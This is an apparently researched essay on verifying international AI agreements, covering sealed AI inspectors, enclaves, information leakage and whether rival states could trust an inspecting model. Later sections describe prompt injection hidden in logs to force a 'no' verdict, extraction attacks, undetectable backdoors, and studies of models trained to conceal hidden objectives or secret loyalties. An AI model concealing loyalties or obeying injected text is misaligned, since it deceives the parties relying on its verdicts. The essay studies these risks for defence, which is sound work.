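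Her main reason is what she calls demonstrable control, which means the watching state has to limit what it collects and be able to prove it has done so. A fixed camera does fairly well, since both sides can agree on its resolution and where it points. A human inspector does less well, because nobody can stop inspectors from looking around or check what they remember. AI makes the problem worse. A state used to have a reasonable idea of which details to hide, but it can't easily predict what a rival's AI will infer by combining many details that look harmless. The rival could reassure it only by explaining the system, which would reveal how advanced its AI is. Even then, the rival's own experts may not fully understand how a neural network reaches its results.

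Signing an agreement exposes a state mainly through monitoring that needs its consent. If a rival's satellites and AI systems will watch the state with or without an agreement, signing one adds no exposure. AI may even reduce the security risk of inspections in such cases, because a state has little reason to hide the location of a base that anyone can find in commercial images.

However, an agreement that relies on satellites usually includes a promise not to hide from them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a rule in the arms-limitation agreements of the 1970s. The more information a rival's AI can extract from satellite images, the more a state reveals by giving up camouflage. Morić and Korda's plan requires even more openness. They argue that a satellite hundreds of kilometres away cannot measure a warhead's dimensions or composition, and that nuclear states have themselves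 published clearer photographs of warheads. This is a good answer for any single image, but Vaynman is more concerned about what AI could extract from many images.

AI monitoring can make it easier to confront a state that cheats. A state that discovers a violation with a secret satellite may hesitate to publish the evidence, because that would help the rival hide from the satellite in future. If an AI system directs analysts to a commercial photograph instead, other governments can examine the photograph without trusting the system. But the monitored state can also use AI to fake satellite images or design decoys. In one experiment that Vaynman cites, a few specially designed stickers on a street sign caused an image classifier to mistake it for a different sign. Analysts can usually expose a fake image by comparing it with images from other sources, though this might take days.

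Language models have improved since Vaynman wrote, which strengthens both sides of her argument. Better models should make fewer strange mistakes but also extract more military information from whatever a state reveals.

### When the banned activity looks like ordinary business

Some activities are hard to monitor from outside no matter how good the analysis is. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and classifies each by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. A state needs more information to detect cheating when the uses are hard to distinguish, and inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others when the technology is widely used.

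| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements rely on national intelligence or limited access |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accept intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom-right combination the "dead zone". Their evidence comes from case studies, so the classification involves judgement, and it covers only 24 technologies. The framework also deliberately leaves out politics. Still, it explains why states have accepted inspectors in nuclear plants but failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons, which can closely resemble equipment for clearing debris.

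Military work is also hard to recognise in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol to strengthen it. In September 2025, President Trump announced at the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system" (Fluegel, 2025).

There was little follow-up that year, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by someone who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years. The White House released no plan, and the American delegation submitted no working paper to the meetings in Geneva that December. It held a lunchtime event instead. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno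 suggested that AI could help states complete their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his closing paragraph without connecting it to AI, and the speakers avoided questions about how to confirm that an AI verification system worked.

On 1 September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reported that the Biological Weapons Convention's working group had five negotiating days left to complete its recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification.

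DiNanno's suggestions would mostly help analysts notice something odd. They would not reveal whether a laboratory working on a dangerous pathogen wanted a vaccine or a weapon. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI could also model what biological surveillance can detect, which would help a state plan its work around the gaps.

By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, most AI work falls in the dead zone. Companies and armies use the same kinds of model on the same chips, and the owner of a data centre can switch it from civilian to military work by loading different software. Rakotoarimanga (2026) similarly notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that an update can change a military command system's abilities without changing how its hardware looks. AI analysis can make banned work easier to recognise only if that work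 leaves a distinctive pattern of purchases, heat or movement.

Negotiators could limit something visible from outside. New START counted every heavy bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it actually carried, so inspectors did not have to verify each bomber's load. An AI agreement could similarly count every data centre above a certain size against a state's limit, whatever the data centre computed. Satellites, power records and AI analysis would work well for checking compliance with such a rule. But the rule would also restrict hospitals, banks and other users whose computing threatened nobody, and a state that wanted to exempt them would have to let somebody check what their computers were doing.

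## Can an AI inspector read secrets and report only whether the rules were kept?

An inspector has to see a rival's secrets to find out what its computers are doing, and under most bilateral agreements the inspector works for the other side. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* draws on 31 agreements, and in 58 of their 61 bilateral mechanisms the parties inspect each other directly.

Companies that hire auditors rely on contracts to protect their secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists clean rooms (isolated places for examining sensitive files), clean teams (people kept out of decisions where what they learned could create a conflict of interest), and penalties for auditors who mishandle what they see. Auditors of a leading AI developer would need such rules because they would read computing records, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs. Between rival states, the penalties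 would do little to deter misuse, because the inspector's own government would have to enforce them and would also most want the secrets.

The main proposal for easing the trade-off between transparency and security is to replace the human inspector with an AI model. The model reads the laboratory's code, logs and plans inside a sealed computer and outputs a verdict in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. The operators then erase the model, whereas a human inspector would remember what they had read.

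### The sealed environment

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) call such a system a Trusted Capable Model Environment in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. They introduce it with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model, a prompt, input constraints (each fortune is a 32-bit whole number) and output constraints (the answer must be "first" or "second").

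The environment must be stateless, so that the model retains nothing from the data. It also needs explicit information-flow control: the parties fix in advance what may enter and leave, and can verify that the machine is running the model, prompt and limits they chose. Finally, the model must be good enough at the task, and trustworthy enough, for both sides to accept its answers.

In an extreme version, engineers would build an openly published model into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to erase its memory. In a more ordinary example, a regulator uses a model to check whether a business stores private data safely. The model reads the business's code and database and outputs only "YES" or "NO". An arms inspection would work the same way, with a rival state in place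 of the regulator.

Erasure has to cover the model's whole state, because deleting selected memories is unreliable. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) reports tests in which ChatGPT and Copilot stored details about users that did not appear in the memory the users could see. Copilot denied storing a birth date, then disclosed it in response to an adversarial prompt. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed single exchanges from a model's memory, but an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held them. An inspecting model avoids this problem if every inspection starts from the same frozen copy.

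Commercial chips already offer a partial version of the sealed computer, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The chip encrypts its memory so the machine's owner can't read it. It also signs a hash of the software it is running, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Before sending any data, each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it approved.

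### Questions that cryptography can't express

The computer scientist Andrew Yao posed the millionaires' problem in 1982, and cryptographers can solve it without a trusted machine. In secure multi-party computation, the parties exchange encrypted pieces of a calculation and learn only the result. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about its secret data is true without revealing the data. An article in Lawfare argues that privacy-preserving techniques like these would let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets.

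But somebody has to write the question as an exact calculation. That is easy for "Do the declared jobs add up to fewer than 10²⁵ operations?", though nobody knows how to do it for "Does this program have a hidden way to load weights prepared earlier?" or "Do these plans describe an attempt to get round the limit?" Re-running declared work doesn't answer these questions either, but a model that reads code and prose can at least try to judge them.

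| | Multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted model environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best suited to** | Exact calculations on several parties' secrets | Precise statements about one party's secret | Judgements about code, plans and other unstructured material |
| **What the parties rely on** | Mathematical assumptions, sometimes also that certain parties do not collude | Mathematical assumptions | The sealed machine, and the model's ability and honesty |
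| **What drives the computing cost** | Size of the calculation | Size of the calculation | Running the model on the material |

In principle, cryptography could protect the model's own calculations, which are only arithmetic, but it is too slow for now. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 1,000-token analysis would take about three and a half days. Running a model in an enclave, by contrast, adds less than 7% to its normal running time. The cryptography would also confirm only that the model gave a particular answer, not that the answer was right.

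Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker than a mathematical proof, and that this is partly unavoidable because a question in ordinary language may have no exact mathematical form. They suggest using the model for the unstructured part of the work and cryptography for whatever can be written as a calculation.

### What the tests found

The only experiment in the 2025 paper tested a task better suited to cryptography. Shumailov and colleagues generated a thousand random networks and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, whether a proposed colouring gave any two connected points the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and accepted only 14% of the correct colourings. An inspector with that error rate would accuse most of the parties that had complied. The model wrote a correct program for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. Later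 models are much stronger, so the result is mainly a reason to use ordinary software for exact questions like this one.

Duddu and He built and tested a working version. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Ministral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2) in an enclave and gave them three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding the categories that several private collections share, and answering questions from a private database. They also attacked the models with prompts designed to extract protected details.

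The enclave alone gave almost no protection against these attacks, because the secrets leaked through the models' answers. So Duddu and He trained the models to withhold protected details and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite any that revealed them. The table gives the range of scores across the three models, where 1 means that the output fully matches the correct answer.

| Task | Score, without and with safeguards | Attacks that extracted a secret, without and with safeguards |
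|---|---|---|
| Private document | 0.64–0.81, then 0.62–0.80 | 59–100%, then 1–3% |
| Shared categories | 0.68–0.78, then 0.64–0.69 | 49–100%, then 2–4% |
| Private database | 0.64–0.69, then 0.62–0.67 | 80–100%, then 0–3% |

A leak rate of 1% is too high for repeated use. If each attack succeeds independently 1% of the time, 100 attacks have a 63% chance of extracting at least one secret. The true rate may be higher, because Duddu and He counted only the names, places, dates and contact details that a detection program found in the text. However, their models wrote free-text answers, and a model restricted to "yes" or "no" can leak far less per answer.

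The safeguards took longer to run than the models did. An answer about a document took 2 to 3 seconds, the check added about 9 seconds, and any rewriting added another 29. Signing the evidence of what had run added less than 0.2%. Searching the database took more computation because the model had to read every record to hide which ones mattered. Duddu and He consider this impractical above 100,000 records, so an inspector would have to sample a large laboratory's logs.

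These tasks are much easier than judging whether a laboratory has broken a treaty, and the small models' scores would be too low for that job. Nobody has yet published a comparable test with a leading model and a realistic set of research files.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial that went further in protecting real secrets. Google DeepMind loaded its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a sealed enclave and ran it on test prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Google's weights and the evaluators' prompts both stayed private. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, judged the answers, so the trial tested the enclave but not an AI inspector.

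The trial also required more trust than a rival state could give. Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that signed and verified the evidence about the enclave. Some of its code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect all of it. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computing costs did.

### An inspection from start to finish

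Suppose states A and B agree that AI agents may fix bugs and test models for safety, but need a person's approval for each experiment aimed at making the next model more capable. B wants to know whether a laboratory in A with 400 projects under way kept this rule over the past three months. The inspection could have five steps, based on the general scheme of *Auditor in a box*, a proposal with a working prototype.

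1. **Agree the question.** The two sides settle on "Did AI agents run any such experiment without approval?" They define its terms, try the wording on invented files and sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the steps and the permitted output.
2. **Fix the model.** They choose a model whose weights both can examine and record its hash. The sealed machine computes the hash again when it starts, which took about a minute for the models that Duddu and He used.
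3. **Load the data.** The laboratory has already given B hashes of its project records, which fix the contents without revealing them. B picks 40 projects at random. The laboratory encrypts their records and sends them to the machine, which checks them against the hashes.
4. **Compute the verdict.** The model reads the code, logs and plans. A short program that both sides have checked combines the 40 findings into one "yes" or "no" and blocks everything else. It treats an unreadable finding as a "yes".
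5. **Destroy the state.** The operators cut the power and wipe the storage. B keeps the signed verdict and the hashes.

If 20 of the 400 projects broke the rule, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. However, if the model wrongly flags 1% of compliant projects, a laboratory that fully complied has a 33% chance of being reported for a violation.

The prototype has run plans like this in a real enclave. In its main worked example, which is much simpler, a company learns only what share of a user's chats concern work. Anyone can currently sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and no determined opponent has tried to break the prototype.

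### What a hundred answers can reveal

A yes-or-no answer can carry one of two messages, two answers can carry one of four, and *n* answers can carry one of 2ⁿ. A hundred answers therefore reveal at most 100 bits, or about a dozen letters of text, whatever the inspector has read and even if it tries to leak secrets. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, so copying it this way would take more than a billion inspections of 100 questions.

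The limit holds only if B can observe nothing except the answers. If the machine sometimes gives no answer, each question has three possible outcomes, and B can learn up to 158 bits from 100 questions. If B can also distinguish 16 finishing times, B can learn up to 4 more bits from each question. Duddu and He dealt with a similar problem by making the model produce the same number of tokens every time, so the running time did not depend on the answer.

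More frequent answers can also leak more information. In one scheme Scher and Thiergart describe, one country writes a classifier, and the other runs it on its own AI traffic and sends back only "permitted" or "not permitted". With a million requests a day and one answer per request, a rigged classifier could send its maker up to a million bits a day, or 125 kilobytes. Giving a single answer for the whole day's traffic would limit this to one bit.

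Even a few bits can be dangerous if they answer the right questions. Suppose B wants to find a secret site in a country of 10 million square kilometres. Each yes-or-no answer can rule out half of the remaining area ("Is it in the northern half?"), so 24 questions are enough to locate the site to within one square kilometre. Learning a 128-bit encryption key would take 128 questions, one for each bit.

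Both sides therefore have to approve the questions as well as the number of answers. In *Auditor in a box*, a model inside the sealed machine compares each question with the agreed scope and rejects any that fall outside it. This check could miss a series of questions that look reasonable one at a time. "Is the site within 200 kilometres of the declared power station?" sounds like a compliance question, but the answers to several like it would reveal where the site is. A would have to review the whole list, including questions from earlier inspections, and work out what B could learn from all the answers together.

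### Wrong verdicts

A false accusation could wreck an agreement, so *Auditor in a box* includes an appeal. The accused side has a fixed time to correct an error in its data or propose a second question whose answer would clear it. For example, it might show that a suspicious name belongs to an internal product. The sealed machine examines this evidence too, so the accused side doesn't have to reveal it. A public log records failed appeals, which would expose a side that kept editing its files until they passed.

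The proposal is too optimistic that appeals would resolve nearly every dispute. An innocent laboratory may lack a record that proves its innocence, and nobody appeals when the inspector misses a violation. Scher and Thiergart would send flagged material to a multinational committee in a room without network connections. That may produce better judgements, but it again exposes secrets to people, who can remember what they read.

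Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, adds that a failed check may come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cheating is less risky if the other side usually blames malfunctions, but the agreement soon collapses if it treats every fault as a violation. He wants the parties to study typical errors in advance and agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, for deciding whether the cause was error or malice. He asks outside experts, among other questions, what those steps should be.

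The laboratory can also try to cause a wrong verdict. Because it has a copy of the inspecting model, it can test passages of text until it finds one that reliably makes the model answer "no", then hide that passage in a log, which is a form of prompt injection. As a defence, the machine can choose at random among several approved models once the data is loaded, so the passage has to work on all of them. Each side can also add a secret filter that looks for such passages and can output only a few bits.

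### Missing and forged records

A laboratory could leave the banned project out of the files it hands over, or write a second, innocent set of plans for the AI inspector to read. If only 60% of violations appear in the files and the inspector catches 95% of those, it catches 57% of all violations. Even a more capable model that caught every violation in the files would catch only 60% overall.

Hashes make forgery harder if they are made early enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes devices that tap the wires between a group of AI chips and the outside world and record hashes of everything that passes. The auditor can later demand the original data for any hash. The operator can't substitute invented data, because its hash wouldn't match the recorded one.

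This approach works for traffic that a machine can record as it happens. It is much less useful for plans and meeting notes, because people can lie when they first write them. An inspector could check the notes against the recorded traffic for contradictions, but people could also plan a violation without writing it down.

*Auditor in a box* proposes to address omissions by first sending a human auditor into the laboratory. The auditor looks around, decides which questions matter and connects the sealed machine to the laboratory's live systems, then returns periodically to check that the connections still work. Companies may accept this, and the AI evaluation organisation METR has already placed a tester inside Anthropic. A rival state may be less willing, because it would have to admit the kind of visitor that the machine was meant to replace.

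None of these methods cover undeclared data centres. When a reader raised this in the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important and said his design did not cover it. An AI inspector therefore still depends on chip registers and searches for hidden sites.

### Hardware that neither side has to trust

An enclave is only as trustworthy as the company that made it. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip and vouches for the chip's signature, so anyone who obtained those secrets could make an open machine look sealed. Trask and colleagues' guarantees hold only if the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire. China could hardly count on that from two American companies, and Cankaya doubts that states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own". Enclaves can also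 leak secrets through side channels, such as the time or power that a calculation takes. Duddu and He did not test attacks that exploit these channels.

The rivals could instead build simple hardware together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification as one of the more suitable areas for joint research. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States also shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built equipment.

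Simple devices have fewer places to hide a backdoor. But a model that can judge a laboratory's code needs some of the most complex chips, and neither side could examine every circuit in them. Joint construction is therefore more promising for the parts around the model, such as the device that makes the hashes or the gate that lets out a single bit.

Cankaya's design is meant for two sides that will never trust the same processor. Each side brings its own computers to a guarded room inside the data centre, with no network connection to the outside. The two sets of computers run the same check on the same records and compare results, and only the agreed verdict leaves the room. B relies on its own computers for the right answer, and A relies on the walls, guards and gate to protect its secrets. Any spyware on B's computers would still have to get its findings past A's controls.

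The room needs constant protection. Sensors would monitor for radio or sound signals, and guards would watch who touched the equipment. An attacker could practise on a replica, but each attempt at the real site would have to defeat every layer of defence without being noticed.

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, preferably less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets for a working draft he published to attract criticism, and he calls its analysis of possible attacks under-developed. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, he reports that participants at a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a first version, with monitoring devices fitted outside the chips and a separate group of computers that could release only limited information. Even perfect hardware would run a model with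 a hidden loyalty to one side as reliably as an honest one.

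## Why would both sides trust the inspecting AI?

An intent-aligned inspector serves whichever side controls it. If state B sends such a model to inspect a laboratory in state A, A will suspect it of spying for B and of reporting a violation whenever that suits B. If A supplies the model, B will suspect it of covering up for A. Better intent alignment does not remove either suspicion.

### Whose intent should the inspector serve?

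Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with their instruments. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the host's check that the equipment leaks no secrets "certification", and the inspecting side's check that it reports the truth "authentication". Each check is fairly easy alone, but they conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. For an inspecting AI, a sealed environment helps with certification, but authentication also requires the model inside it to be honest.

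A neutral inspector would have to follow the instructions that both sides have signed and ignore requests from either side alone, including the side that built it. This works as long as the instructions are clear. But if A and B disagree over whether heavily retraining an old model counts as "training a new model", they have no shared intention for the inspector to follow. It would be safer for the inspector to report that the text does not settle the question than to guess, because by guessing it would be deciding a dispute that nobody had authorized it to decide.

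Both sides can tolerate an inspector that makes some mistakes, but corruption does more damage than ordinary error. Suppose the inspector catches 80% of violations, and B thinks there is a one in four chance that A has corrupted it so that it always clears A. B might then estimate a 60% chance of detecting a violation by A, far above the 25% that the compliance condition required in the earlier example. But A knows whether it has corrupted the inspector. If it has, it knows it won't be caught, so the inspector doesn't deter it.

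### Who inspected whom in past agreements

States that signed two-party agreements rarely used a neutral inspector. In Uppsala University data for 1959 to 2015, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms. They also did so under 53% of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, while 26% relied on a body that the treaty created and 21% on an existing outside body.

States use a neutral institution for inspections partly for practical reasons. Two states need only two inspection teams, but 50 states that all inspected each other would need 2,450 pairings of inspector and host. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This may explain why institutions carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections (those that follow a suspicion) in the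 dataset, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms, but 13 cases are too few to be sure.

Mutual inspection can be rigorous. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored treaties by the intensity of their verification, and three of the top four were between Washington and Moscow: START I, New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Centre attributes this to both powers having equal incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks.

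This history suggests that in an AI agreement between two states, each would send its own inspecting model and believe that model's report. An agreement among many states would more likely need a shared model. But the data show what negotiators accepted, not how well the inspections worked, and many of the bilateral mechanisms come from the same pair of rivals, so they are not 61 independent choices.

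The recommendations came from a two-day research event in April 2026 and differ in emphasis. The Uppsala University team would start with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, while preparing for an international AI inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider bilateral exchanges insufficient and want a purpose-built organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because states have tended not to accuse violators backed by a great power.

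### Who could supply the model

| Source of the model | What the parties have to trust | Who could corrupt the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's own | The host trusts the seal; anyone else who relies on the verdict trusts the inspecting state | The inspecting state |
| Joint training | Each side's ability to notice tampering by its partner | Either partner, or a supplier of data |
| An open model | The developer, and the public's tests | The developer, its government or a supplier of data |
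| A third country or international body | The supplier's independence and security | Either rival's intelligence service, staff or contractors |
| Several models that vote | That most are honest and fail for different reasons | Whoever controls enough votes |

Each side could inspect with its own AI model, much as Cankaya's proposal already has each side run the same check on its own computers. *If you can't trust then verify*, a popular account of the proposal, claims that decades of American and Russian talks never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, though each trusted its own chips. If the two results differ, a neutral party's computer in the same sealed area could examine the files, or a human team could come. Disputes would be few when the check is an exact calculation, because both computers should get the same result if each side runs it honestly. But even honest models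 can easily disagree about whether a research plan breaks a treaty, so the neutral party would have much more to decide, and a state looking for an excuse could hide a false accusation among the disagreements.

**A jointly trained model.** MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure for nuclear instruments that could serve as a pattern. The two sides design the device together, using only parts that both fully understand. The host certifies several copies. The inspecting side picks one at random to use and takes at least one other home to dismantle. If the host has rigged five of ten copies and the inspecting side dismantles one, the chance that it uses a rigged copy and dismantles a clean one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. Rigging more or fewer copies would lower that chance. If the inspecting side dismantles three copies, the host's best chance falls to about 13%.

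Random selection would help both sides trust the chips that run an inspecting model, but not the model itself, since every copy of the weights is identical and a neural network is a black box even to the people who trained it. MacArthur and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier projects had only partly demonstrated joint development and that how to carry out random selection in practice was poorly understood.

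To guard against tampering by a partner, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to outsiders who find flaws. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The sensors had a certified, predetermined resolution, and the observed state could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. As Bucknall and colleagues note, this let the parties limit verification to information they had already agreed to share. But a model's judgement is harder to specify and measure than a camera's resolution.

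Some people in China are interested in this approach. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that a safety pledge without outside verification does little to reassure Washington. Dong wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

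The two sides could use **an open model**, which would avoid most of the cost of joint training and which both could test for as long as they liked. But its developer would still be subject to some government's authority. Many developers also publish a model's weights without its training data, and reading the weights doesn't show how the model reaches its verdicts.

**A model from a neutral supplier** may not be trustworthy, because one side could secretly control the supplier. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, appeared neutral. But from 1970, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, American and West German intelligence rigged its products so they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought them. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) adds that South American military dictatorships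 used the machines without realising that the CIA owned the company.

International bodies have been vulnerable too. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* relays a Washington Post report that American technicians who installed and ran equipment for UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s hid antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications, without the UN team's knowledge. Hans Blix, who led the next inspection team, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that disclosures about covert intelligence operations had badly hurt the UN's credibility.

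An AI inspectorate could end up depending on outsiders in the same way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. An inspectorate that couldn't hire people able to build or examine its own model would have to buy one, probably from a company in one of the countries it inspects. Giving the inspectorate less to do would limit the risk from this dependence. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes a jointly governed technical secretariat that would receive only narrowly specified records, such as reports of chip use.

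If A and B each supply a model and the two models vote on whether A has violated the agreement, the voting rule matters as much as the models. A's model can block any accusation against A if both must report a violation, and B's model can block any acquittal if both must clear A. A third model would have the deciding vote whenever the two disagreed.

Deciding by majority vote among three models limits what one corrupt model can do. Suppose each model independently catches 80% of violations and wrongly accuses 5% of compliant laboratories. The table gives the results under this rule.

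| Models | Violations caught | Compliant laboratories accused |
|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 90% | 0.7% |
| One always answers "compliant" | 64% | 0.25% |
| One always answers "violation" | 96% | 10% |

Even with one model corrupted in A's favour, 64% is well above the 25% threshold. However, models from different companies often learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Anyone who controls two of the three models can also decide every verdict.

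### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A model has a backdoor if it behaves normally except when a hidden signal, or trigger, makes it act in a way its maker chose. A secret loyalty is a broader concept, which *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines as covertly advancing a particular principal's interests while appearing to operate normally. An inspector with such a loyalty might judge every laboratory correctly except the one it serves. Geelhood (2001) warned of this danger in nuclear inspections, where functional tests would not find a hidden feature in a measuring device unless the host supplied the signal that set it off.

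*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors can't be found by any efficient test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the model's answer on any application by changing the application slightly. An AI inspector that answers "yes" or "no" is the same kind of model.

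Write the two answers as +1 and −1, and let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h̃* the backdoored one. The holder of the key can turn any input *x* into a nearly identical *x*′ with

*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish *h̃* from *h*. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The proof comes in two strengths:

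- A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any such model so that a tester who can only submit inputs will not find even one on which it differs from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of the internet's security already does.
- A backdoor can also stay hidden from a tester who has the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and assumed that certain mathematical problems about lattices and about patterns hidden in random data are hard to solve.

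In the constructions behind the stronger result, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether other popular training methods are equally vulnerable, so their result doesn't establish that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. But it does mean a clean test result can't, in general, prove that a model has no backdoor.

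A newer proof limits what an attacker can do through the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns the rule that triggers it during training. A defender with the weights, the training procedure and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and recover the rule. This means an attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

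But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an inspecting state may have none. Recovering a trigger's rule from examples is also a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker plants through the random numbers, edits to the weights or tailored training inputs.

### What audits have found

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises an "auditing game" in which Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Other teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. Several teams with access to the training data found it, but the team without that access did not.

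Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more models in *AuditBench*. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

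| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and were then penalised in training for confessing. Access to the model's internal activity helped with some models, but less than the best conversational tools did.

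A stronger investigator might do better. But all 56 models contained something hidden and the investigator knew this, so the experiment did not measure how often it would wrongly accuse a model with nothing hidden. That error rate would matter just as much to rival states.

Lamerton and Roger's models more closely resemble a disloyal inspector. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician when a user already held suitable views. The models did so in about 70% of the intended situations and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. Auditors who could only converse with the models or prompt them to continue text found nothing until they knew whom the model favoured. Even then, no single technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. States that inspect each other know which loyalty to look for, but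 these results suggest that this isn't enough. However, the parties to a joint inspector would have access to its weights, which these auditors lacked.

### Can control over training replace an audit?

Since audits of finished models are unreliable, the two sides could control how the model is made. They would agree on the code, examine the data together and re-run random parts of the training to confirm the record. To prevent tampering with the random numbers used in training, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties generate them jointly. For example, A and B could each commit to a secret number by publishing its hash, then reveal the numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose its number at random. Scher and Thiergart would have the sealed machine confirm that the weights in use are the ones training produced, though they warn that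 existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

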